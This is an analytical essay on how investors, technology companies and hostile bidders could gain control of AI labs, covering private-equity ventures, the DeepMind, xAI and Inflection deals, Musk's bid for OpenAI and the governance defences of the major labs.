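
OpenAI (2026) says it owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it. Quartz (2026) reported before the launch that OpenAI would also keep shares with extra votes. Outside investors get a guaranteed minimum return, but their profits are capped, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

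The 17.5% guarantee is very generous. If it compounds, $4 billion becomes about $9 billion after five years, almost the same return the fund earned in the successful buyout above, but without the risk shown in the last column. The Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* described 17.5% as roughly the minimum a private equity fund might target. Even xAI paid only about 12% on its fixed-rate notes.

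OpenAI was presumably paying for access to possible customers as well as for capital, since its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Vinn and Hu, reporting for Reuters, found another motive. A separate venture could take on the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease cost pressure on the lab itself before an IPO.

The investors' returns have a guaranteed minimum and a capped maximum, so their stake resembles a loan. They have less to gain from reckless growth than ordinary shareholders would. OpenAI has more reason to push for growth, because it will presumably have to make up the difference if the venture earns too little.

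Reuters reported in March, while the parties were still negotiating, that the four leading firms would get seats on the venture's board and influence over how the companies they owned used OpenAI's technology. It also reported that OpenAI was offering early access to its newest models. OpenAI's launch announcement confirmed none of these terms. Only early access could affect a model's release. A lab that has promised it to important partners has a reason to hand over a model before it has finished testing, although early access would not let a fund order a release.

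Anthropic's venture, Ode, looks more like a partnership of equals. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in around $300 million, and Goldman Sachs put in $150 million (Small, 2026, *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture*). If shares and votes are proportional to investment, each of the three largest investors has about 20%, and the financial firms together could outvote Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman calls Ode a standalone company, and it is run by the two founders of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May. But Ode's business depends on Claude, which still belongs to Anthropic, so the other shareholders would be unwise to antagonize Anthropic.

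Thoma Bravo, a large owner of software companies, declined to join the ventures because its managing partner doubted their long-term profits and many of its companies were already using AI tools. Other investors told Vinn and Hu that a big private equity firm could already deal with OpenAI and Anthropic directly without investing. This objection seems strong against Anthropic's terms, which included no guaranteed return, but weaker against OpenAI's.

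None of this gives the firms a vote on what either lab trains or releases. They have much more authority over the customers. A fund that owns a chain of clinics can tell it to adopt an AI system, and can also decide how many people will check the system's output.

### What happened when buyout firms bought nursing homes

Clinics are a realistic example. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), which introduced the venture, described a group of physician practices using Claude for documentation, medical coding and compliance reviews. The best evidence on how buyouts affect safety also comes from healthcare.

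In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and counted deaths during the stay and in the 90 days after it.

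They first compared changes at the homes that private equity firms bought with changes at other homes. By this comparison, buyouts raised the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average. But the homes took healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide worse care.

To get round this, Gupta and colleagues used differences in how far patients lived from private-equity-owned homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so those who live near a private-equity-owned home are more likely to go there, whatever their state of health. The researchers estimated that going to such a home raised the death rate by 11%. Their figures imply an average of very roughly 15 deaths per 100 patients, so the increase would be one or two more deaths per 100.

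After buyouts, nursing assistants provided 3% fewer hours of care per patient each day, and the nursing homes' interest payments rose by more than 200%. The homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk, who may have depended more on the assistants.

The funds didn't pick homes at random, and the researchers acknowledge they could not fully correct for this. But they compared each home with its own past and found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the funds bought them. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) supports their findings. It found more emergency visits, more avoidable hospital admissions and higher costs among long-stay residents in 302 acquired homes.

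*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* covered more than 21 million Medicare patients with five conditions. Among heart attack patients, the 30-day death rate was 1.4 percentage points lower at hospitals that private equity firms had bought. Death rates for the other four conditions did not differ significantly. So private equity ownership doesn't make healthcare deadlier everywhere, and its effects depend a good deal on the details of the business.

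### How much of this applies to AI

The incentive to cut what customers can't see is the part of the nursing-home result that best applies to AI. Just as a family visiting a nursing home can't easily tell whether it has enough assistants at night, a company buying an AI service can't easily tell how thoroughly the developer tested the model or how well it guards the weights. An owner with interest to pay and a sale to prepare for will be tempted to save money on both testing and security.

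The comparison with nursing homes is weaker in other ways. Governments provide about 75% of an average nursing home's revenue, and frail patients mostly go to the nearest home. Businesses can compare AI models and change supplier, though Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Vinn and Hu that switching gets much harder once a company has built a customised model into its systems. A lab's staff can also leave for better jobs more easily than most nursing assistants can, which makes cutting their budgets riskier for the owner. The 11% figure applies to frail people in nursing homes, so it can't be used to estimate the danger from a lab that a fund owns.

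Competition can restrain firms owned by private equity, but it protects only people who can choose between providers. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* found that nursing homes owned by private equity firms competed harder than others where competition was strong, and took more advantage of their market power where competition was weak. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model were never the lab's customers, so a lab could neglect them and still win every customer it wanted.

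### Smaller developers are likelier targets

A fall in AI valuations would not easily bring the leading labs within buyout firms' reach. In October 2026 OpenAI cut the target for its funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). A week later OpenAI was still worth $1.25 trillion, and its value would have to drop by about 96% to match the price of Electronic Arts.

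A developer that has fallen behind but still has loyal business customers is a more plausible target. Suppose one has revenue of $500 million a year but spends $300 million running its models and $400 million training new ones, so it loses $200 million. A fund could stop the training and turn that loss into a $200 million annual profit. Buyers would pay a low multiple of that profit because the models would be ageing, perhaps five times, or $1 billion. The fund could borrow $600 million of the price and put in the other $400 million itself.

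Suppose the running costs include $40 million for security and monitoring misuse of the models. Cutting all of it would raise profit to $240 million and the sale price, at the same multiple, to $1.2 billion. The fund's stake would rise from $400 million to $600 million, a gain of 50%, as long as nothing went wrong before the sale. A careful buyer might notice and pay less, but the accounts would show the saving at once and might never show the added risk.

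Such a buyout could also do some good. If the company stopped training new models, one fewer company would be competing to build more capable ones, and a solvent owner may protect the weights better than a company that can't pay its engineers.

How much this matters depends mainly on what the old models can do. If they only summarise documents, a careless owner is mostly a problem for the customers. If they could help someone break into a power company's network, the weights would stay dangerous long after the developer had stopped competing with the leading labs. The fund would also be looking for another buyer within a few years, and would have a duty to its backers to get a good price.

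## Buying a lab, or hiring its people and licensing its models

The usual buyers of AI developers have been technology companies, not buyout firms. Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. Elon Musk has merged companies he already controlled, first the social network X into xAI and then xAI into SpaceX. Since 2024 several large companies have used licence-and-hire deals, in which they hire a company's key staff and license its technology without buying the company.

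| | Full acquisition | Merger under one controlling owner | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Stay with the lab, which the buyer now owns | Stay with the lab, inside a larger group | Key people join the buyer; the rest stay |
| Weights | The buyer controls them | The same person still controls them | The lab keeps them; the buyer may get a copy |
| Votes | The buyer gets all of them | The lab's other investors swap their shares for shares in the group | Usually unchanged |
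| Liabilities | Usually stay in the lab, so the buyer's investment is at risk | The same | Stay with the lab, though claimants may sue the buyer too |
| Who must agree | The lab's board and shareholders | The same, but one person may dominate both sides | The lab's board, and each employee who moves |

After a licence-and-hire deal, two companies may be able to run the same model, each under its own safety rules.

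### Google's promises to DeepMind

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 without giving a price. Reports put it at $400 million to $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014). Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who later led Anthropic's first funding round, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations.

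If Tallinn is right, the sellers gave up money for this board, and there is little public evidence of what they got in return. Outsiders learned of it only through a leak. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that the board had met and was mostly educating its members. A year later DeepMind still would not name them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's quietness, telling The Guardian that doing its long-term work well mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a fair defence of slow work, but it doesn't explain why the members' names had to be secret.

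DeepMind created a public panel for its health projects, with unpaid members who could speak freely. The panel closed after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching, so one idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

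The founders had little bargaining power because Google owned the company and covered its losses, which were £477 million in 2019. They could threaten to leave, but the models and computers would stay with Google.

According to Hassabis, the sale agreement also restricted military use. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, reports in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis said the term covered all of DeepMind's technology and also ruled out intelligence work. DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's first AI principles ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google removed the prohibitions from its principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change.

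In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

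Turner had drafted a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to him. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. DeepMind workers in London asked Google to recognise two unions. Their requests included an independent ethics body, much like the one Tallinn thought Google had promised twelve years earlier.

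### Why the promises gave way

Google has not published the sale agreement, so outsiders can't check the exact wording of the military term or whether it expired. Google might also argue that the term never covered Gemini, which comes from a unit that Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its research groups. Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract, so he is not a neutral source, but other reporting supports his account of the contract.

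A promise in a sale agreement is hard to enforce after the sale, however it is worded. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it. DeepMind's sellers had taken their money, its founders worked for Google, and DeepMind was not going to sue its owner. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it holds a share that elects directors and does not work for the company that made the promise.

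Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work without anyone's goodwill. He decided instead to build trust and take part in discussions when safety questions came up. Turner argues that his participation produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract, though he accepts that it may have averted something worse.

This kind of influence also depends on who holds the position. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

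The sale to Google removed DeepMind's power to decide for itself whether to refuse the Pentagon, but an independent DeepMind might not have refused either. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, signed a similar contract, and so did xAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only leading lab to refuse. The Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

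### X, xAI and SpaceX

When one person controls both merging companies, the merger doesn't change who controls the models. The main conflict is over money, because the same person can influence the price from both sides.

Musk announced in March 2025 that xAI had bought X in an all-stock deal. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt), and no outside bidder tested the price. At those values, X's shareholders received about 29% of the combined company.

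SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI's shareholders therefore received about 20% of the combined company. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026).

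The price can favour a controlling owner who holds a larger share of the lab than of the buyer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion buys a lab worth $150 billion, but values it at $250 billion and pays in its own shares. The merged company is worth $1.15 trillion. The lab's shareholders get 20% of that, or $230 billion, which is $80 billion more than their lab was worth. The buyer's shareholders lose the same $80 billion. Someone who owns 40% of each company gains $32 billion on the lab and loses $32 billion on the buyer. Someone who owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the lab gains $40 billion and loses $32 billion, coming out $8 billion ahead.

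No one has shown that SpaceX overpaid for xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presented the deal as a rescue, contrasting SpaceX's government contracts with xAI's debts and low revenue. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' legal liability, called the merger a "fiduciary stress test". SpaceX's record IPO four months later suggests the merger didn't deter investors, though SpaceX might have been worth more per share without xAI.

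SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger, a common structure in which the target merges with a subsidiary of the buyer and survives as a separate company that the buyer owns. The structure let xAI's shareholders defer tax until they sold their new shares. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, explained in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* that the target's earlier liabilities also do not necessarily pass to the parent. Someone suing over the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot spread would therefore normally have a claim on xAI's assets, not SpaceX's. This separation ended for xAI's debt a month later, when SpaceX replaced it with a loan of its own.

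The approvals were a minor obstacle. In a triangular merger, state law usually doesn't give the buyer's shareholders a vote, and Musk could have won one anyway. US merger-filing rules also exempt deals between companies if the same person holds at least half the votes in each. xAI's outside investors ended up holding shares in a company where Musk could outvote everyone else.

### The possible merger with Tesla

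In October 2026 Musk said merging SpaceX with Tesla, his car company, would be "a good idea". He said both companies had formed special committees to explore it at shareholders' request, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A special committee is a group of directors, meant to be independent, who examine a deal on behalf of the other shareholders.

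SpaceX confirmed that its committee was evaluating a combination. Tesla said more loosely that its committee was considering "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. The companies' quarterly filings gave no agreed terms or structure, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Scott's *Independent Committees Hold The Key As Musk Eyes Historic Tesla* (2026) reported that the matter was still with the committees on 30 November.

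Musk would have a harder time getting this merger approved. Tesla's shares carry one vote each and he holds well under half of them, so the other shareholders could defeat it. Some shareholders sued over a similar deal, Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company that Musk chaired. Delaware's courts criticised Musk's involvement in the process but ruled in 2022, and again on appeal in 2023, that Tesla had paid a fair price.

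If SpaceX bought Tesla, the voting power of Tesla's shareholders would depend largely on which class of SpaceX shares they received. SpaceX's *S-1/A* put Musk's share of the votes after the IPO at 82.4%, of which 81.1 percentage points came from his ten-vote Class B shares. Even if SpaceX bought Tesla with one-vote Class A shares and Musk received none of them, it would have to issue at least 2.4 new shares for every existing one before he lost his majority. A merger of two companies of similar size would need only about one. Tesla's shareholders would therefore lose their ability to outvote Musk, while his control of xAI's models would hardly change.

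### How Microsoft took over most of Inflection without buying it

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, Simonyan was a researcher, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection trained its own models and offered a free chatbot called Pi. Microsoft had already invested in the company and lent it money.

On 19 March 2024, four months after preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. Britain's competition authority later found that this meant nearly the whole team. The fullest public account of the deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), which describes these arrangements:

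- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased Inflection's credit line and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
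- It agreed to let some of the people it had hired give Inflection technical support for a time.

The CMA removed the prices Microsoft paid Inflection from its published decision. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver of claims at $30 million. It says Microsoft hired the founders and 70 employees, which works out at about $9 million per employee. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Don Butler's argument for accepting Mira Murati's terms at Thinking Machines relied on a payment like this.

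Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy all of Inflection. It already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand. The licence nevertheless covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, which presumably included the model weights. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters.

Inflection kept its technology, its debts and its shareholders. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a cap on how many messages Pi's free users could send, to reduce the load on its chips.

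Inflection was also a public benefit corporation. It kept that status, but most of the people who could build its models now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary company.

### Is hiring a team a merger?

The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. A company that merely buys equipment or hires people on the open market acquires "bare assets", which don't count as an enterprise.

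Microsoft argued that it had only hired people from Inflection and licensed its models. It said that Inflection's employees had resigned individually, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting jobs at Microsoft. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone, and that Microsoft's own licence was meant to protect its new employees from lawsuits if they used what they knew.

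The CMA disagreed. It considered the development team the core of an AI business, because AI products quickly become obsolete without people to improve them. Microsoft had gained a group with established projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. A team with relevant know-how could therefore be an enterprise even without a licence.

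The support agreement is good evidence for the CMA's view. If Inflection's new staff needed the old team's help to keep things running, much of the working business had left with that team. But the CMA didn't say how many people have to move before hiring counts as a merger, so a company that hires a few leading researchers still can't be sure whether it will be treated as one.

The CMA's jurisdiction also depended on Microsoft's ties with OpenAI. It required a combined share of at least 25% of UK chatbot supply, which the CMA found by counting ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products. Inflection added no more than five percentage points. A buyer without a stake in a popular chatbot might escape review for the same deal.

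The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, more than five months after the team had moved to Microsoft. Pi had a very small share of visits and had failed to build a user base, and rivals could copy its main attraction, a friendly conversational style that Inflection called emotional intelligence. Inflection's service for businesses was only beginning. If the CMA had objected, it could have ordered Microsoft to give up the licence, but it could hardly have ordered the engineers to return to Inflection.

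In November 2024, Germany's competition authority also treated the deal as a merger in substance, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for a review.

### Five more deals

The prices below for Adept, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq come from press reports at the time. The American Action Forum says Adept's founders and about 66% of its staff left for Amazon. The Scale AI figures come from a February 2026 letter by US Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal. Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* describes the terms at Windsurf and Groq.

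| Company | Buyer | Price | What remained | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | About a third of the staff | No, though it trained its own models |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | The chatbot service and most of the staff | No, though it trained its own models |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | More than $14 billion for a 49% stake | The company, under a new chief executive | No, it supplied training data |
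| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The coding tool and most of the staff, which the start-up Cognition soon bought | No |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The company and its cloud service | No, it designed AI chips |

Of the companies whose staff were hired and models licensed in this way, Inflection came closest to being a frontier lab. Its models did fairly well against OpenAI's on standard tests. Nobody has yet done such a deal with a leading lab. Companies also still buy AI firms outright. In December 2025, for example, Meta agreed to buy the AI agent company Manus.

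One attraction of a licence-and-hire deal is that the buyer can leave the company's legal problems behind, but this may not work if the buyer was close to the product that caused the harm. Google made such a deal with Character.AI, and families who said Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children sued both companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google go ahead, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases.

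### Avoiding merger review, or rescuing start-ups

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before most mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026) and then wait, usually for 30 days. The law covers purchases of voting shares and assets. It doesn't cover hiring a lab's staff, and a non-exclusive licence to the lab's models generally doesn't count as buying an asset. A hiring and licensing deal worth billions of dollars can therefore take effect before regulators have reviewed it.

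FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using talent acquisition deals to get around merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The law firm Mintz (2026) quotes him as saying that technology companies had recently made such deals without notifying regulators. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, warned against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a talent deal even if the companies had not submitted a merger filing, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Neither official announced a case against a particular deal.

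The senators' letter urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any deals that broke antitrust law. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, calls the deals "de facto" mergers that take talent from smaller rivals and risk raising prices and stifling innovation. Ferguson partly blamed the previous administration, whose aggressive enforcement, in his view, had pushed companies into this workaround.

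Defenders of these deals say the deals rescue start-ups that would otherwise fail. The CMA's findings support this for Inflection, which would have faced significant challenges in winning customers from its competitors. The argument fits Groq much less well, because investors had valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025 and Nvidia reportedly paid about three times that three months later.

The other defence is that people should be free to change jobs. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the AI industry has benefited from that. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor.

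But employees could still resign during a merger review. The review would delay the payment to the company, the licence and the waiver of claims, which make the deal more than a set of job changes. The main harm would be to a start-up that is nearly out of money and may lose its staff while it waits. Regulators could limit that harm by deciding quickly and by requiring notice only when a buyer both hires most of a company's technical team and pays the company.

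Even a well-designed review would cover only competition. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, without regard to who would set the safety rules for its models afterwards. If a buyer hired a leading lab's staff and licensed its models in the same way, the safeguards in the lab's charter would apply only to the remaining company. Anthropic's trustees would still elect most of its directors, and OpenAI's foundation would still appoint OpenAI's, but the people who trained the models would work for the buyer.

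The directors would still have some power over such a deal, because the company has to grant the licence. They could refuse it or instruct the managers to refuse. The buyer could hire the staff anyway, but the staff would have to train new models without the old weights.

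## Hostile bids: Musk's offer for OpenAI and the defences labs have now

Microsoft needed Inflection's board to agree before it could license the company's models. A buyer rejected by a board can still make a hostile bid, which is an offer to buy control of a company despite its board's opposition. Elon Musk made one for OpenAI in February 2025, and the board rejected it within a week.

### How a hostile bid works

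A hostile bidder for an ordinary listed company appeals directly to the shareholders. In a tender offer, it offers to buy their shares, usually well above the market price and on condition that enough of them accept. In a proxy contest, it asks them to elect its own candidates to the board, who can then agree to a sale. Bidders often do both at once.

The best-known defence is a rights plan, or poison pill, which dilutes a bidder's stake. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and its plan takes effect when anyone acquires 15% without the board's approval. A bidder buys 15 million shares. Every other shareholder may now buy one new share at $25 for each share they own. If they all do so, there are 185 million shares and the bidder's stake falls from 15% to 8.1%. Because the company sold the new shares at half price, each share is then worth about $38.50, and the value of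 the bidder's holding falls from $750 million to about $578 million.

Bidders almost never trigger such a plan. Because the board can cancel it, a bidder may try to replace the directors first. A staggered board slows this down. If nine directors sit in three groups and shareholders elect one group a year, the bidder has to win two annual elections to get a majority.

These defences mostly delay a bid, because directors find it hard to keep refusing an offer that the shareholders who elect them want to accept. Musk offered about $44 billion for Twitter in April 2022. Twitter had a staggered board, and it adopted a rights plan with a 15% threshold the day after the offer became public, but its directors agreed to sell to him ten days later.

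### The $97.4 billion offer

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI in 2025 had no shareholders, so neither a tender offer nor a proxy contest could have won control of the company. Musk had to make his offer to the nonprofit's directors.

On 10 February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, including its controlling stake in the for-profit subsidiary. The offer did not cover the interests of Microsoft and the other investors. Musk's own lab, xAI, was part of the group. The other backers included Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital, Joe Lonsdale's venture firm 8VC and a fund belonging to the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel, according to *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025).

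Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion if Musk liked. On Wednesday, Musk's lawyers told the court hearing his lawsuit against OpenAI that he would withdraw the bid if the company stopped converting to a for-profit business. On Friday, the board unanimously refused. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt wrote that the filing had added "new material conditions" and that the offer was "in fact not a bid at all", according to CBS News' *OpenAI unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid*. He said the board had also rejected Musk's original offer.

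OpenAI's directors had firm legal grounds for rejecting Musk's bid. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and did not have to take the best price, as Nolan (2025) explained in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*. An ordinary Delaware board can also turn down a bid, but once it decides to sell control for cash, it generally has to seek the highest price for shareholders.

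### A minimum price for the nonprofit's interest

The $97.4 billion bid still caused OpenAI trouble, because the company was planning to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares as compensation. Regulators would want to know whether the compensation was fair, and the bid gave them a figure to compare it with. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Bloomberg that the board could refuse the bid but could not ignore what it implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. Nolan reported that the offer was much higher than what Altman had planned to pay. California could block the conversion if it decided that the nonprofit was getting too little.

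Giving the nonprofit more would leave less for OpenAI's other owners. SoftBank was then discussing an investment that would value OpenAI at up to $300 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $97.4 billion would be 32.5% of the company, leaving 67.5% for investors and staff. Each further $10 billion for the nonprofit would reduce their share by another 3.3 percentage points.

OpenAI later dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. After the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion. This was more than Musk had offered, but only because OpenAI's valuation had risen. At a valuation of $300 billion, the same stake would have been worth $78 billion. The nonprofit also kept the right to appoint the directors, which Musk's group would have taken over. It is unclear how much the bid affected these terms, because the attorneys general of California and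 Delaware were also reviewing the plan.

The bid was also an imperfect guide to what the nonprofit's interest was worth. The owner of a competing lab might pay extra to weaken OpenAI, and a bidder who expects a refusal can name a high price at little risk.

### Musk's motives and the court's response

Musk said he wanted OpenAI to become "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". Altman called the bid an attempt to slow down a competitor. Musk promised to withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion, which suggests that owning OpenAI was not his only aim. The promise fits either explanation, because cancelling the conversion would satisfy someone who sincerely thought it was a betrayal, and the disruption would benefit a competitor whether or not the bid succeeded.

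Musk's bid weakened his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had argued that OpenAI could not transfer a charity's assets for private gain, and OpenAI pointed out that he was now trying to buy those assets himself. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued, writing that the bid undermined his "claim of irreparable harm" (Fortune, 2025). Courts normally grant the kind of order Musk sought only to prevent harm that money could not repair later, and his offer had put a monetary value on the assets he wanted to protect.

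OpenAI countersued in April, calling the offer a "sham bid" and alleging that the media had learned of it before the board did, according to WIFC. That August the judge refused to dismiss the countersuit, which accused Musk of a years-long campaign of harassment, Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* reported. Her ruling let OpenAI pursue its claims without deciding whether they were true. The May 2026 verdict against Musk didn't settle whether the bid was genuine either.

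### A bidder with unlimited money

Suppose a bidder who could pay any price wanted to choose the chief executive of Anthropic, SpaceX or OpenAI, and no government blocked the purchase. The bidder would start by buying every share that the people in control don't own.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the bidder gets | About 44% of the general vote | At most 17.6% | None on the choice of directors |
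| Directors it can elect alone | None | None | None |
| Who could still let it in | Founders and trustees | Musk | The OpenAI Foundation's board |

At Anthropic, these shares would cost nearly $1 trillion at the IPO price. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would gain votes if the bidder bought them, but the ordinary shares' total vote would still not exceed 49.9%, and the founders hold about six percentage points of that.

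The bidder's best chance in a shareholder vote would be a split among the founders. If they deadlocked, the votes of their special share would go the way the ordinary shareholders voted. The bidder would by then dominate that vote, so a founder who abstained would in effect be helping the bidder.

A bidder that won that vote would still get only three of the seven board seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. For a majority, the bidder would need the support of one of those four, and the trustees could remove any director who gave it. The trustees would probably also learn of the bid in advance. According to loops, the charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify them before a majority of its shares changed hands.

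At SpaceX, the bidder can't buy Musk's extra votes even if he is willing to sell. His ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when he sells them, and SpaceX can issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities, according to Sen, Kerber and McGee. If another holder of ten-vote shares sold to the bidder, Musk's percentage of the votes would rise.

A bidder for SpaceX also couldn't remove Musk by persuading the directors to dismiss him. Wang and Binnie report that the company's provisions give him an effective veto over his own removal, which governance experts say goes further than is normal even for companies with two classes of shares.

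SpaceX has further defences that would matter if Musk's holding shrank. It said in its IPO filing that Texas law and its own charter and bylaws could make tender offers and proxy contests more difficult, Herbst-Bayliss reported. Anthropic also has a later defence, a staggered board, which takes effect only after the founders' special share expires.

Someone who bought out Microsoft, SoftBank and every employee would own about three-quarters of OpenAI, but the Foundation would still appoint all the directors. To gain control, the bidder would have to make the Foundation an offer, as Musk did. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If the bidder offered ten times that, the directors could lawfully refuse, but they would have to believe that controlling OpenAI did more for humanity than a charity with $1.67 trillion could. The attorneys general would probably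 want a say in the decision.

### The weakest route

Anyone seeking control would have to win over the fewest people by targeting Anthropic's trustees. Zinner reports that they choose new trustees by majority vote and can serve any number of terms. Three make a majority whether four or five are in office, so three people could choose the future trustees and, through them, most of the board. A bidder has no vote on who the trustees are, and a trustee who took its money would betray the trust's purpose. Someone the trustees already admire is a greater danger, because that person wouldn't need to pay them.

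Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission ends up with the trust's special share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But if a bidder or a buyout fund owned nearly all the shares, almost no one else would be able to sue to enforce that purpose.

Waiting for Anthropic's founders to leave would take longer, especially if their named successors can keep the special share in force. Money is unlikely to tempt them, since each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Control of SpaceX depends on Musk alone, so it could change much more suddenly if he died or decided to sell.

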